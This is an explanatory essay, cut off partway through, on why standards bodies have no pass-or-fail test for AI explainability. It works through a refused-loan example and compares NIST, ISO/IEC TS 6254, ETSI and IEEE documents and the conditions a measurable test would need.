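# Why there is no settled technical standard for AI explainability and interpretability

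## What is an AI explanation, and what is a technical standard?

AI explainability is how far people can understand the reasons for an AI system's output. Lawmakers ask for it, and researchers have developed many methods that aim to provide it. Standards bodies, the organisations that write shared technical rules for everything from plugs to encryption, have published vocabularies, catalogues of methods and documentation duties, but no test that an explanation can pass or fail. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists explainability techniques among the topics that still need significant foundational work before standardisation. The reasons lie partly in what an explanation of an AI system is and partly in what a standard is, and both terms differ somewhat from their everyday meanings.

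### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on the output of a *model*, a mathematical function that takes in facts about an applicant and returns a number. Here, the number is the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay. A training procedure, not an employee, set the function's internal numbers by adjusting them until the estimates fitted the bank's records of earlier loans. The facts the model takes in, called its *features*, are monthly income, existing debt, years in the current job, and payments missed in the last two years. This applicant's estimate is 22%, and the bank lends only when the estimate is below 15%.

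The applicant asks why. "Because 22 is more than 15" is true but useless, because the applicant wants to know how the function got 22% from income, debt, job and missed payments. How hard that is to answer depends a great deal on the function.

It might be a scorecard, where each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points and the total sets the estimate. A person with a pencil can redo the sum. A scorecard is an *inherently interpretable model*, meaning one simple enough in structure for a person to follow how it decides. Here the explanation is just the calculation written out, so it has no room to misreport the calculation. (Simplicity does run out. Most people could follow a scorecard with four features and nobody would enjoy one with four hundred, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between them.)

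Or the function might be a neural network that mixes the features together through millions of internal numbers. The bank's engineers can look at every one of those numbers and still not see a reason for the estimate. They can, however, run a second procedure that analyses the trained model from outside, for instance by changing the applicant's features a little at a time and recording how the estimate changes. The result is a *post-hoc explanation*. It is separate from the model and usually far simpler, so it can be wrong about the model. Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. An explanation can be unfaithful even if it is clear, plausible and welcome to the applicant.

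Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local* explanation covers one output, for example, that this applicant's estimate was high mainly because of two missed payments. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over all the cases it handles, for example, that income matters more than any other factor. Both can be true at once, since this applicant may have an ordinary income. An auditor who suspects that the bank's model works against people from one part of town needs a global explanation, but the applicant could do very little with one.

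Many local explanations take the form of a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For the refused applicant, the explanation might start from the 10% estimate a typical applicant gets, then add nine percentage points for missed payments and five for existing debt, and subtract two for a long spell in the same job, which makes 22%. The model need not compute these contributions separately. If missed payments raise the estimate only for people who are also heavily in debt, the two features produce the increase together, and somebody has to choose a rule for dividing it between them.

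### Requirements, recommendations and background

Nearly all AI standards are documents, though the word "standard" can also mean a physical reference object, such as a weight a laboratory uses to check its scales. NIST takes its definition from Guide 2, a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under Guide 2, a standard is a document that people have agreed on by consensus and that a recognised body has approved. It gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, to achieve the best possible order in some activity. Companies mostly adopt standards by choice, although a contract or regulation can require one. EU law presumes that a company following certain standards has met the matching legal duties.

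The verb in each provision of a standard determines whether the provision is binding. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters of European standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. If a standard says "the lender shall give each refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal", a lender that gives no reasons does not conform. If the standard said "should" instead, the lender could give no reasons and still claim to conform.

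Drafters also classify each clause as *normative* or *informative*. Normative text sets out what users of the standard must, should or may do. Informative text gives examples, background and rationale. If an annex describing a dozen ways to explain a neural network is labelled informative, nobody is obliged to use any of them. A document on explainability can therefore be detailed and useful to engineers without setting any requirement that a product could fail to meet.

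The "shall" sentences in a standard can set two kinds of requirement. A *process standard* sets what an organisation must do or document. For the bank, it could require staff to name the explanation method they use, record who approved it, and keep a copy of every explanation for five years. A *performance standard* sets a result that the product must achieve under a stated test. For example, it could say that the model's decision shall change in at least 90% of test cases when an assessor takes the two features given as the main reasons and resets them to typical values. A bank could meet the process standard while sending customers reasons that had nothing to do with their refusals. That would be harder under the performance standard, but someone would have to justify testing two features, decide whose values count as typical, and defend the 90% threshold.

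NIST favours performance-based standards in general, because they specify the outcome and let companies choose how to reach it. It acknowledges that such standards need agreed metrics, and that process-based frameworks matter most where those metrics are missing. AI still lacks most of the metrics it would need. Of the 28 projects that the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI had published by June 2024, NIST counted three that focused on measurement.

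A performance standard also needs a threshold, and a threshold that suits one use often doesn't suit another. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards describe families of tests and that each sector set its own thresholds. For explanations, banking bodies rather than a general AI committee would decide how accurate the reasons in a refusal letter have to be. This division of labour is sensible, but it assumes that a family of tests for explanations already exists.

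### Checking that a product conforms

A requirement is of little use unless someone can check whether a product meets it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who draft standards and regulations, defines *conformity assessment* as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. Such assessment includes testing, inspection, auditing and certification.

An earlier draft of the same guide, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), breaks the work into stages, which for the bank would go roughly as follows. An assessor selects a sample, perhaps 200 refusals from the past year, and checks case by case whether the explanation sent to the applicant meets the requirement. Someone then reviews whether the sample and the checks were adequate and decides whether they show that the bank conforms. If they do, the assessing body issues a statement saying so.

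The assessor might be the bank itself (a first-party assessment), a customer with an interest in the product, such as a smaller lender that wants to buy the bank's model (second-party), or a body independent of both (third-party). Under the drafting guidance, authors should write requirements so that any of these assessors could carry out the demonstration. This rules out requirements that only the model's builders can understand and requirements that depend on an assessor's taste. The guidance also allows authors to put a test method next to a requirement where necessary for *repeatable* and *reproducible* results. Roughly, a result is repeatable if the same assessor gets the same answer twice, and reproducible if a different assessor gets it too. The 2026 edition lists the comparability of results among its five principles.

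According to Bisconti and Galisai, standardisation assumes that stable methods exist and that independent parties who apply them get consistent results. They think AI unsettles this assumption because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a standard has to define how much variation is acceptable before anyone can say that two results agree. The bank's scorecard would give 22% every time, but a language model that drafts the bank's refusal letters might write the same applicant a different letter on each run. Bisconti and Galisai also write that for many AI systems, nobody can explain the internal mechanism in a way that engineers accept as proof of safety, so an assessor has to rely on tests, statistics and structured argument.

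Conformity assessment also comes late because, as NIST notes, someone must first define the practice to assess against. Certifying explanations would therefore require a standard for them, which a committee would first have to approve.

### Consensus in a committee and agreement in a science

Guide 2 makes consensus part of the definition of a standard. The current edition of ISO and IEC's rulebook for technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026) keeps a 2004 definition of consensus. Under that definition, consensus is general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, reached through a process that involves trying to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicts. Consensus in this sense need not be unanimous, and it does not mean that experts agree something is true.

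The committee's chair judges whether consensus exists, in consultation with the committee manager. The leadership also decides, case by case, whose interests count as "concerned". Opponents who state their objection in minuted meetings and maintain it have a right to be heard. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve the disagreement, but it need not succeed. ISO/IEC state explicitly that sustained opposition is not a veto, though the losing side can appeal.

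National standards bodies then vote on the draft, with one vote per country in the joint committees. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, a draft can become an International Standard with 23 votes in favour and seven against, even though all seven opposing countries have recorded technical objections. If a committee cannot resolve the technical issues in time, it may publish a lesser document, a Technical Specification, while it waits for agreement.

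This process is a reasonable way to get competitors and governments to use one document. Scientists reach agreement without a chair or a ballot. They agree, when they do, because separate groups keep getting the same result and attempts to refute it fail, and a good enough experiment can undo that agreement. A committee can agree on something that scientists still dispute, and scientists can agree on something that a committee does not.

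Committee members who disagree about which attribution method faithfully explains a refused loan may still all accept the wording "the provider should choose an explanation method appropriate to the audience". If nobody sustains an objection, the chair can find consensus, but the dispute about methods remains unresolved. The committee could also approve one method by a vote of 23 to seven, which would make it standard but not necessarily faithful. NIST warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be unhelpful, counterproductive "or even technically incoherent".

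A method can also be beyond serious scientific dispute and never become a standard. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a new project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least four of them (five in larger committees) must commit experts to the work. A proposal without enough experts ordinarily fails, however good the science is. Committees should also cancel a project, or turn it into another kind of document, if the market would adopt something else before it is finished.

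So a committee's approval of a text on explainability is weak evidence that anyone can measure explainability, and the absence of a standard does not show that nobody can. A better test is whether two assessors who visit the bank separately would reach the same verdict on a given requirement. If the standard requires that every refused applicant receive written reasons within thirty days, both will check the dates and agree. If it requires that the reasons be meaningful to the applicant, one may well pass letters that the other fails. They might also disagree if the letter must give the reasons that actually moved the model's estimate, because even with all the model's arithmetic available, they might extract the reasons from it in different ways. Which parts of explainability can a committee write as requirements that two independent assessors would judge alike?

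## What have standards bodies published, and do they mean the same thing?

NIST has sorted AI topics by how ready they are for standardisation and put explanation techniques in the least ready group. Other standards bodies have still published documents on explainability, but these mostly describe methods or require records. Their definitions of explainability differ enough that assessors using different ones would reach different verdicts on the same refusal letter.

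### NIST's three tiers

NIST divided the topics in its 2024 plan into three tiers. Topics in the first tier urgently need standards and are ready for them. Those in the second need more scientific work or maturity first, and those in the third need "significant foundational work".

NIST used four criteria for the sorting. It asked whether experts and other interested parties had identified a clear, widely recognised need for an international standard, and whether global participation would make the standard better, faster or more widely used. It also asked how valuable an early standard would be, for example as a basis for later ones, and whether the science was strong enough or could become so. NIST applied these criteria by judgement, without scores, and it acknowledges that the field still needs a rigorous way to assess readiness. The tiers are therefore an informed opinion, although NIST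 consulted widely. It received more than 65 comments before drafting the plan and 57 on the draft, and held listening sessions with companies, governments, academics and civil society.

Explanation techniques are in the third tier because, according to NIST, researchers have proposed many but there is a lack of evidence about how useful they are and for what purposes. Nobody has established, for instance, whether a feature attribution helps a refused applicant decide whether to appeal, or helps a loan officer catch the model's mistakes. A committee that chose a technique today would not know what it was good for. Even a perfectly faithful explanation might not be useful. Whether explanations are faithful is a further problem, which NIST does not rely on here.

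NIST adds that anyone discussing such standards should consider how far testing and transparency could bring similar benefits. In some cases they could. An auditor who suspects the bank's model of discriminating against one part of town can compare refusal rates for otherwise similar applicants from different areas, without knowing why the model refused any of them. But that comparison doesn't tell a refused applicant the reason for the refusal.

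The third tier also includes the design of working arrangements between people and AI systems, which NIST calls human-AI configuration. One difficulty it shares with explanation techniques is that the result depends on what people do with a system's output as well as on the system.

The first tier includes what NIST calls transparency among AI actors, which means developers, deployers and users sharing information about a system's training data, test results, intended uses and components. Researchers have already studied the documents that carry this information, such as model cards, which are short, structured summaries of a model. So NIST considers a standard feasible for what a software vendor tells the bank about its model, but not yet for techniques for explaining a refusal to the applicant. The difference makes sense because a vendor already knows where its training data came from,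 while somebody has to work out why the model produced a 22% estimate.

NIST also places terminology in the first tier, meaning that people could soon agree on the terms, though they have not yet agreed on "explainability" and "interpretability". It regards the existing international vocabulary as a starting point and wants further alignment, particularly on newer terms such as fine-tuning and red-teaming.

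NIST has not moved explanation techniques out of the third tier since. It reissued the plan in April 2025 with minor editorial updates, and a January report from NIST (2026) repeated the list of urgent topics. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), webinar slides from March, shows the same three tiers, with interpretability and explainability still in the third. The slides also list fifteen standards projects or series to which NIST contributes, on subjects from incident reporting to performance metrics for classification, but none is about explainability.

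A NIST pilot project has the same gap. NIST is writing "zero drafts", unusually complete proposals that it will hand to standards bodies so that their committees can start further along. It looks for topics with a "science-backed body of work". From a shortlist of four, NIST chose public documentation of models and datasets and a general framework for testing, and it released a full draft of the first in July 2026. The other two candidates were maps of AI concepts and terminology, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. A shortlist of four can leave out many worthy topics, so the omission of explainability proves little by itself, but it fits with the third-tier placing.

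### A catalogue of methods

In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, the fullest official document on the subject. It describes approaches and methods for making AI systems explainable and gives guidance on which ones suit which aims. Its intended readers include developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by a system's decisions.

About 25 pages of the document are a catalogue of methods, most of which fall into four families. The first, *empirical analysis*, studies a model through its behaviour, for instance by examining its errors in detail or by removing a part and recording what changes (ablation). The second is *post hoc* methods, which the catalogue divides into local and global ones. The third uses *inherently interpretable components*, such as the bank's scorecard. The fourth, *architecture- and task-driven* methods, changes the design of the system, for example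 by splitting its work into steps that people can inspect or making it generate a rationale alongside its answer.

The catalogue is preceded by a taxonomy for choosing among the methods. The first group of properties describes the need, such as the expertise of the audience, the scope of the information, and how complete and deep the explanation should be. The second covers the form of the explanation, which can be numbers, pictures, text, structured output, examples or an interactive tool. The last covers technical constraints, such as how general a method is and how much access to the model it requires.

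The bank could work through the ISO/IEC list for its refused applicant. The audience is a layperson, and the explanation should cover one decision in text short enough for a letter. This narrows the options a fair amount, but it doesn't settle which attribution method the bank should use or how the bank would know that the method had given a wrong answer. ISO/IEC call the list non-exhaustive and present it as approaches that stakeholders "can use to comply with regulatory requirements". Under the drafting rules, "can" expresses a possibility.

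Some of the vocabulary in ISO/IEC TS 6254 is useful, such as its separate terms for two situations in which engineers call a model a "black box". A *closed box* is a system from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs. An *opaque box* is a system whose structure does not make its criteria intelligible, even to someone who can see all of it. A small lender that rents a simple scorecard over the internet faces a closed box, though it may not be opaque. A bank's engineers face an opaque box if they can see every number in their neural network but still can't tell what criteria it uses. A better contract might solve the lender's problem, but it would not help the engineers, who already have full access.

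ISO/IEC also define a quantity that could be measured, *behavioural accuracy*, which is the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system actually makes. In the bank's case, an assessor could use the reasons in a letter to predict what the model would do with other applicants, and count how often the predictions were right. The definition doesn't specify which applicants to use, who makes the predictions, or how many errors are too many, so a committee would have to decide these things to turn the count into a test.

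One annex of TS 6254 covers concerns and limitations. In the March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), the annex's headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and information overload. Most of these are risks in how people receive explanations. No heading covers the risk that an explanation misrepresents the model. All three annexes are informative, so a company can follow TS 6254 without acting on any of these concerns.

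### What the label "Technical Specification" means

TS 6254 is a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. Under the current ISO/IEC rules, a committee can publish a Technical Specification because the subject is still under development or because a draft International Standard did not win enough votes, so the rank alone does not establish that negotiations failed.

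The second reason does not apply to TS 6254, because the committee planned a Technical Specification from the start. BSI, the British standards body, put the original proposal out for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 6254*, and the AI Standards Hub's online database lists the later committee draft as *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*. Both titles include the letters TS. The document's rank therefore suggests that the committee thought the subject immature when it took on the work, but does not show whether countries later disagreed about the contents.

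TS 6254's rank also doesn't explain why it reads as a catalogue, since a Technical Specification may contain normative provisions. The committee chose that approach when it set the scope, which was always to "describe" approaches and methods. If anything, the wording became softer. The proposal included "recommendations" about where the methods apply, while the committee draft and the published edition offer "guidance". Drafters reserve the word "recommendation" for "should" provisions, so the change may have been deliberate, but it may also have been routine editing.

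A Technical Specification is easier to approve than an International Standard. Both need two-thirds of the votes from participating members, but an International Standard also fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 30 countries voted, 20 could approve a Technical Specification against the objections of ten, whereas an International Standard would need 23. The rules also allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, provided that they don't conflict with an existing International Standard. Another group could therefore publish a second document on explainability with different definitions, and both would be valid. The committee must confirm, revise or withdraw a first edition within five years.

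The work was slow for such a fast-moving subject. The text was published more than four and a half years after 11 February 2021, the first date AI Standards Hub gives for the project. It is now entering national collections of standards. INCITS (2026), the US committee for information technology standards, has adopted it unchanged. Adoption gives more people the same vocabulary and catalogue, but it doesn't add the test that the original lacks.

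### Records, logs and levels of transparency

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, took a different approach. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) contains plenty of "shall" sentences that a product could fail to satisfy. They concern documentation, event logs and the accuracy of the system. (ETSI prefers the word "explicability", on the ground that "explainability" is not commonly accepted UK English.)

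The documentation must state the system's purpose, the sources of its data, the role of each source, and who is liable for correcting errors. Describing the methods for judging data quality is "strongly recommended" but not mandatory. The bank would have to write that the model estimates the risk that a borrower will not repay, and that it learned from the bank's own loan records. It would also have to state what those records contributed and which department is liable for correcting mistakes. This information is useful, but it would not tell a refused applicant why the estimate came out at 22%.

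Two assessors would probably agree on whether the documents name a liable party. They would have more trouble with the statement of purpose, which has to be unambiguous. ETSI says it should have only one possible interpretation. If the assessors disagreed about whether a sentence met that condition, that would be some evidence that it didn't.

ETSI requires a running system's documentation to identify which events the system logs, and each log record must show what triggered the event. The record should also give the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. ETSI does not ask for a detailed record of every decision, since that much logging could overload a fast system. If the bank did log its refusal of the applicant, the record might show that version 4 of the model ran at 10:42 on four particular figures and returned 22%. That could matter a good deal if one of the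 figures was wrong, but it would not show that missed payments counted for more than debt.

This emphasis comes from ETSI's focus on security. ETSI wants explicability to make an AI component's part in an action impossible to deny. This is closely related to what security engineers call non-repudiation, which means keeping proof that stops a party from disowning a message it sent. On this view, an explanation is largely an audit trail. It can establish that the model made the estimate and which data it used, but that doesn't explain why those data led to that estimate.

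The numbers in ETSI's specification measure the system too. Designers have to publish the accuracy they expect, and ETSI recommends stating it as *precision* and *recall*. In ETSI's example, a picture contains twelve dogs and ten cats. The system labels eight of the animals as dogs, and five of those are dogs. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are right, 5/8 or 62.5%. Recall is the share of the dogs that it found, 5/12 or about 42%.

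For the bank, precision would be the share of applicants flagged as bad risks who would default, and recall would be the share of would-be defaulters whom the model flagged. Both are hard to measure in lending because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Neither figure depends on the explanations, so the bank could attach a random reason to every refusal letter without changing its precision or recall.

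ETSI's "shall" sentences do not require any explanation method or any check on a method's results. In its clause on these methods, ETSI notes that "different methods can be used" depending on the case and refers readers to an academic overview. For computer vision, it mentions layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to the inputs.

In a normative annex on trust, ETSI describes an AI system as a set of trust relationships covering its data sources, its learning process and its actions. The annex defines the system's overall trust value as the vector sum of the values of those relationships, but leaves the method for obtaining the individual values "for further study".

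The IEEE, an international engineering association, came closer to a graded scale in IEEE 7001 (2021), its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, one of the middle levels calls for a function that explains on request what the system has just done, and the next calls for one that explains what the system would do in a hypothetical situation. Two assessors could agree that a system provides such an explanation, but the levels grade the kind of explanation and do not measure its accuracy numerically.

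Two other IEEE efforts address explainability by name. IEEE 2894 (2024) describes an architectural framework for explainable AI. It is a guide, which in IEEE terms means it suggests alternatives without making firm recommendations. The P2976 project is more ambitious, and its scope includes mandatory requirements that a system would have to meet to count as explainable. Those requirements would come much closer to a pass-or-fail test if the drafters can specify how an assessor should check each one.

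ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) deals with transparency. It classifies the information that organisations may need to share about an AI system, and who needs it. NIST put that kind of information in its first tier. Committees have made the most progress on it because someone inside the company usually has the information already.

### Two letters and five definitions

These bodies also define explainability differently. The differences become important when someone has to judge a particular letter, so suppose the bank is choosing between two letters to send its refused applicant.

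The first letter lists missed payments and existing debt as the main reasons. In this applicant's attribution, those two features added nine and five percentage points to the estimate.

The second letter says the loan is too large for the applicant's yearly income. That is true, and the bank's lending policy forbids such loans. But staff check the policy only after an applicant has passed the model, and this applicant did not pass. Loan size is not an input to the model, so it cannot have affected the 22%.

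| Source and term | Definition | First letter (missed payments, debt) | Second letter (size of loan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, explainability, as reproduced by ETSI | The system can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way humans can understand | Meets it, if these were the important factors | Fails, because loan size did not influence the estimate |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | The system "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for its behaviour | Meets it | Can meet it, because "reasons" include justifications |
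| NIST, explainability | Information about how a system makes its decisions and why it behaved as it did | Covers why, but hardly how | Fails |
| NIST, interpretability | "Enabling humans to understand how to act on system output" | Partly meets it | Fails, because a smaller request would not change the estimate |
| ETSI, explicability | "Property of an action to be able to be accounted for or understood" | Meets it | Arguable |

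The second letter counts as an explanation under ISO/IEC TS 6254, which defines an explanation as expressing either a *rationale* or a *justification* in a way that humans can understand. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision, so it identifies causes that affected what the system did. A justification is information that is "sufficient to choose a given decision" from among the possible ones. A note adds that a justification involves no assumption about which causes affected the system's decision process. The bank's policy on loan size is sufficient to choose refusal, so the second letter expresses a justification. ISO/IEC kept these definitions from the March 2025 draft in the published edition.

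There is a reasonable case for including justifications, because people sometimes care more about whether a decision is sound than about how a machine reached it. In one scenario in TS 6254, a doctor has to tell a patient about a serious illness after using an automated diagnosis tool. The patient will want to know the medical evidence and may not care which pixels of a scan influenced the model's output. ISO/IEC also observe that users of AI systems often want to justify their own actions to other people.

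The refused applicant is in a different position, because the reason in the letter affects what they do next. An applicant who believes the second letter will ask for a smaller loan, but the model will again return 22% and the bank will again refuse. The aims of explainability listed by ISO/IEC include strengthening confidence in a system and making sure that a decision was made for the right reasons. The second letter might do a lot to strengthen the applicant's confidence, but it would defeat the aim of making sure that the reasons were right.

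ISO/IEC suggest that an explanation for end users, such as loan applicants, can pick out inputs under their control and put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A simplified rationale of this sort is easy to defend. The first letter is an example, since it leaves out the two points the applicant gained from a long time in the same job. A justification may have no connection to the inner workings, yet both are called explanations, even though TS 6254 has terms to distinguish them. A standard could require every explanation to be labelled as one or the other, and the bank would then have to admit that the policy described in its second letter played no part in the refusal.

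An assessor checking behavioural accuracy could also find the fault in this letter. The letter implies that the model would approve a smaller loan, and the assessor could submit the smaller request and see that the model refuses it. But behavioural accuracy is defined separately in the list and is not part of what makes something an explanation.

Four years earlier, NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips et al., 2021) had separated explanation from accuracy more sharply, making them separate principles. Under the first principle, a system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs, but the explanation need not be correct. The second is that explanations should be meaningful to their audience, and the third is that they should correctly reflect why the system produced its output. The fourth is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed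 for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The bank's second letter satisfies the first principle and perhaps the second, since it is short and clear, but it breaks the third. To enforce the third principle, an assessor would still need a way to find out what the correct reasons were.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 has "interpretability" in its title but does not distinguish it from explainability. ISO/IEC added the word late, after a proposal and a committee draft that mentioned only explainability. They observe that "some circles" use interpretability for what ISO/IEC call explainability, and they say the field suffers from a "terminological inconsistency". NIST does distinguish the two terms, but its distinction has changed. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the draft of NIST's voluntary guide to AI risks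 defined explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying an algorithm's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose. By 2024 NIST was describing interpretability as knowing how to act on the output. The risk guide, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI, and NIST is now revising the guide.

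Knowing how to act is a demanding condition, and the first letter only partly meets it. An applicant who reads that missed payments and debt were the main reasons might start with the debt. If the contributions add up, reducing the debt to a typical level would lower the estimate by five points to 17%, still above the bank's 15% limit, and the bank would refuse again. Under the same assumption, if the missed payments dropped out of the two-year record instead, the estimate would fall by nine points to 13% and the applicant would get the loan. A letter that said "apply again once your missed payments are more than two years old" would be interpretable in NIST's 2024 sense. It would be more useful to the applicant than the list of reasons but explain rather less about how the model works.

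ETSI's definition is the hardest to apply. It describes a property of an action, while ISO/IEC define explainability as a property of an AI system. ETSI calls explicability and explainability interchangeable, but then defines them differently, using its own definition for the first and the one from ISO/IEC 22989 for the second. Its informal gloss on explicability is "show your working". The scorecard would easily meet that standard. The neural network could meet it too, with a list of several million multiplications, but the list would not help the applicant understand the refusal. As for the second letter, a bank manager can account for the refusal by citing the policy on loan size, but it is unclear from the definition whether that accounts for the model's action or only the bank's.

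"Transparency" varies in the same way. ETSI defines it as an action being open to inspection, with no hidden properties, but adds that this is not intended to override intellectual property protection. ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines it as appropriate information about a system reaching the relevant stakeholders, and notes that disclosing the wrong information can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. A bank that sent each applicant a well-chosen page of information but kept its model secret could be transparent under the ISO/IEC definition, but would find it harder to meet ETSI's.

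ISO/IEC 22989 was supposed to supply the common vocabulary, and both TS 6254 and ETSI's specification cite it as a normative reference. TS 6254 takes several definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, including those of "stakeholder" and "AI system", and adapts its definition of "transparency", but it has a new definition of "explainability". The same ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI is responsible for both documents. The second letter from a bank that claimed to follow official definitions could therefore fail under ISO/IEC 22989 and pass under TS 6254, so an assessor would first have to ask which definition the bank was using.

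## What would a measurable standard need?

With an agreed definition of explainability, an assessor would know what to look for in a refusal letter, but not how to test for it. No single document lists what a pass-or-fail test needs, but metrology (the science of measurement) and recent research on AI evaluation together suggest six conditions. The test needs a defined quantity to measure, a case with a known answer, agreement between laboratories, a score that captures the right concept, a threshold that suits its purpose, and some resistance to gaming.

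The imagined performance standard for the bank included a test that can be checked against these conditions. In this reset test, an assessor takes the two main reasons given in each refusal letter and resets them to typical values. The score is the share of refusals that become approvals.

### The quantity and the known answer

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". One of its examples is a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is the measurand. In a laboratory at 23 °C, the rod is slightly longer, so whoever measures it has to correct the result. If the definition left out the temperature, nobody would know to make the correction, and two careful laboratories could report different lengths for the same rod.

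"How much missed payments contributed to the refusal" does not specify the conditions of measurement. The answer depends on whether the assessor compares the applicant with someone who has a spotless record or an average one, and on whether the applicant's debt stays the same in the comparison. A usable measurand would be "the fall in the model's estimate, in percentage points, when missed payments go to zero and the other three features stay the same". Any competent engineer could measure that, but it may not be what the applicant wanted to know.

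Better wording won't settle everything, because people disagree about what an explanation is. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, set out five philosophical theories of explanation, each of which may need its own metrics. On one theory, an explanation describes causes and effects, so an assessor would compare the letter with the model. On another, from cognitive science, an explanation corrects a fault in someone's mental picture, so the assessor would have to examine the applicant's understanding. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found more than 400 metrics for explanations in 362 sources and still had 41 after merging near-duplicates.

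A laboratory can find out that its method is wrong by comparing its results with a known answer. The relevant standard is ISO 5725. Its current first part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, uses *trueness* for how close the average of many results comes to a true or accepted reference value. According to the 1994 edition of the same document, a reference value can come from theory, from experiments by a national or international organisation, or from joint work by a scientific group. If none of these is available, the average of the measurements themselves serves as the reference value.

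For explanations, theory can supply the correct answer in simple cases. Engineers could write a scorecard in which missed payments add exactly nine points for this applicant, hide it behind an interface, and use an explanation tool to estimate what missed payments contributed. If the tool's estimates average four points, it has a bias of minus five points. Tests on data or models with known answers are among the 41 groups that Dembinsky and colleagues identified. But a tool that is accurate on scorecards may still be inaccurate on a neural network. The bank needs the tool because it doesn't know the correct answers for its network, so it can't check the tool's estimates against them.

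I don't think a measurable standard strictly needs a known answer, since some accepted quantities have no true value apart from the procedure that produces them. The Rockwell hardness of steel, for example, is defined as the result of a test with a prescribed indenter and load. A committee could define an explanation score the same way, but it would then have to show that the procedure measures something that matters.

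### Agreement between laboratories

ISO 5725 treats each test result as the sum of three parts: the average over all laboratories, an offset peculiar to one laboratory, and random error. The offset and the random error vary independently, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

**reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance**

Suppose a committee adopts the reset test with a pass mark of 0.70, and the bank's explanation tool averages 0.75 across many laboratories. Each laboratory draws about 500 refusals at random, so its repeated results have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The laboratories also define "typical" differently. Some reset features to the median of all applicants and others to the median of approved applicants, and the second choice turns more refusals into approvals. If the standard deviation between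 laboratories is 0.15, the total variance is 0.0004 + 0.0225 = 0.0229, which gives a total standard deviation of about 0.151.

Whether the tool passes now depends on which laboratory the bank hires. If the results follow a bell curve, about 37% of laboratories would fail it. Repeating the test in one laboratory hardly helps, because that reduces only the 0.02 variation within the laboratory. Even the average of eight laboratories would fall below 0.70 about one time in six. ISO warns that a gap between a result and a specified value does not establish a real difference if random error could explain it.

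*Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies* (Horwitz, 1995), a procedure for chemists, gives the same variance formula and a way to turn it into a tolerance. With 95% probability, two results should differ by no more than 2.8 times the standard deviation. That limit is 0.056 for two results from one of the bank's laboratories and 0.42 for results from two different ones, so one laboratory could report 0.54 and another 0.96 without either having made a mistake.

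According to ISO, pronounced differences between laboratories may mean that the written method lacks detail. Here the method clearly lacks a definition of "typical", and a committee that supplied one might remove most of the differences. But the resulting agreement wouldn't show that the definition was sound, because the laboratories would agree just as well if the committee had chosen poor values.

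Measuring the spread takes an experiment. Horwitz asks for at least eight laboratories and normally five materials, and ISO adds that the laboratories shouldn't all be specialists in the method. AI has one advantage here, because copies of a frozen model are identical, whereas chemists have to worry about whether every laboratory received the same sample. Systems in live use are harder to compare, because their outputs can vary between runs and their developers keep updating them. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that a result should count as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, and that laboratories should report how much their results vary across runs and hardware.

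ISO 5725 is also limited to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. A written letter or a list of four attributions doesn't qualify until someone turns it into a score.

### Construct validity

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, notes that a test can reproduce the same score while missing much of the concept it is meant to measure. Laboratories can therefore agree on a score that means little. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

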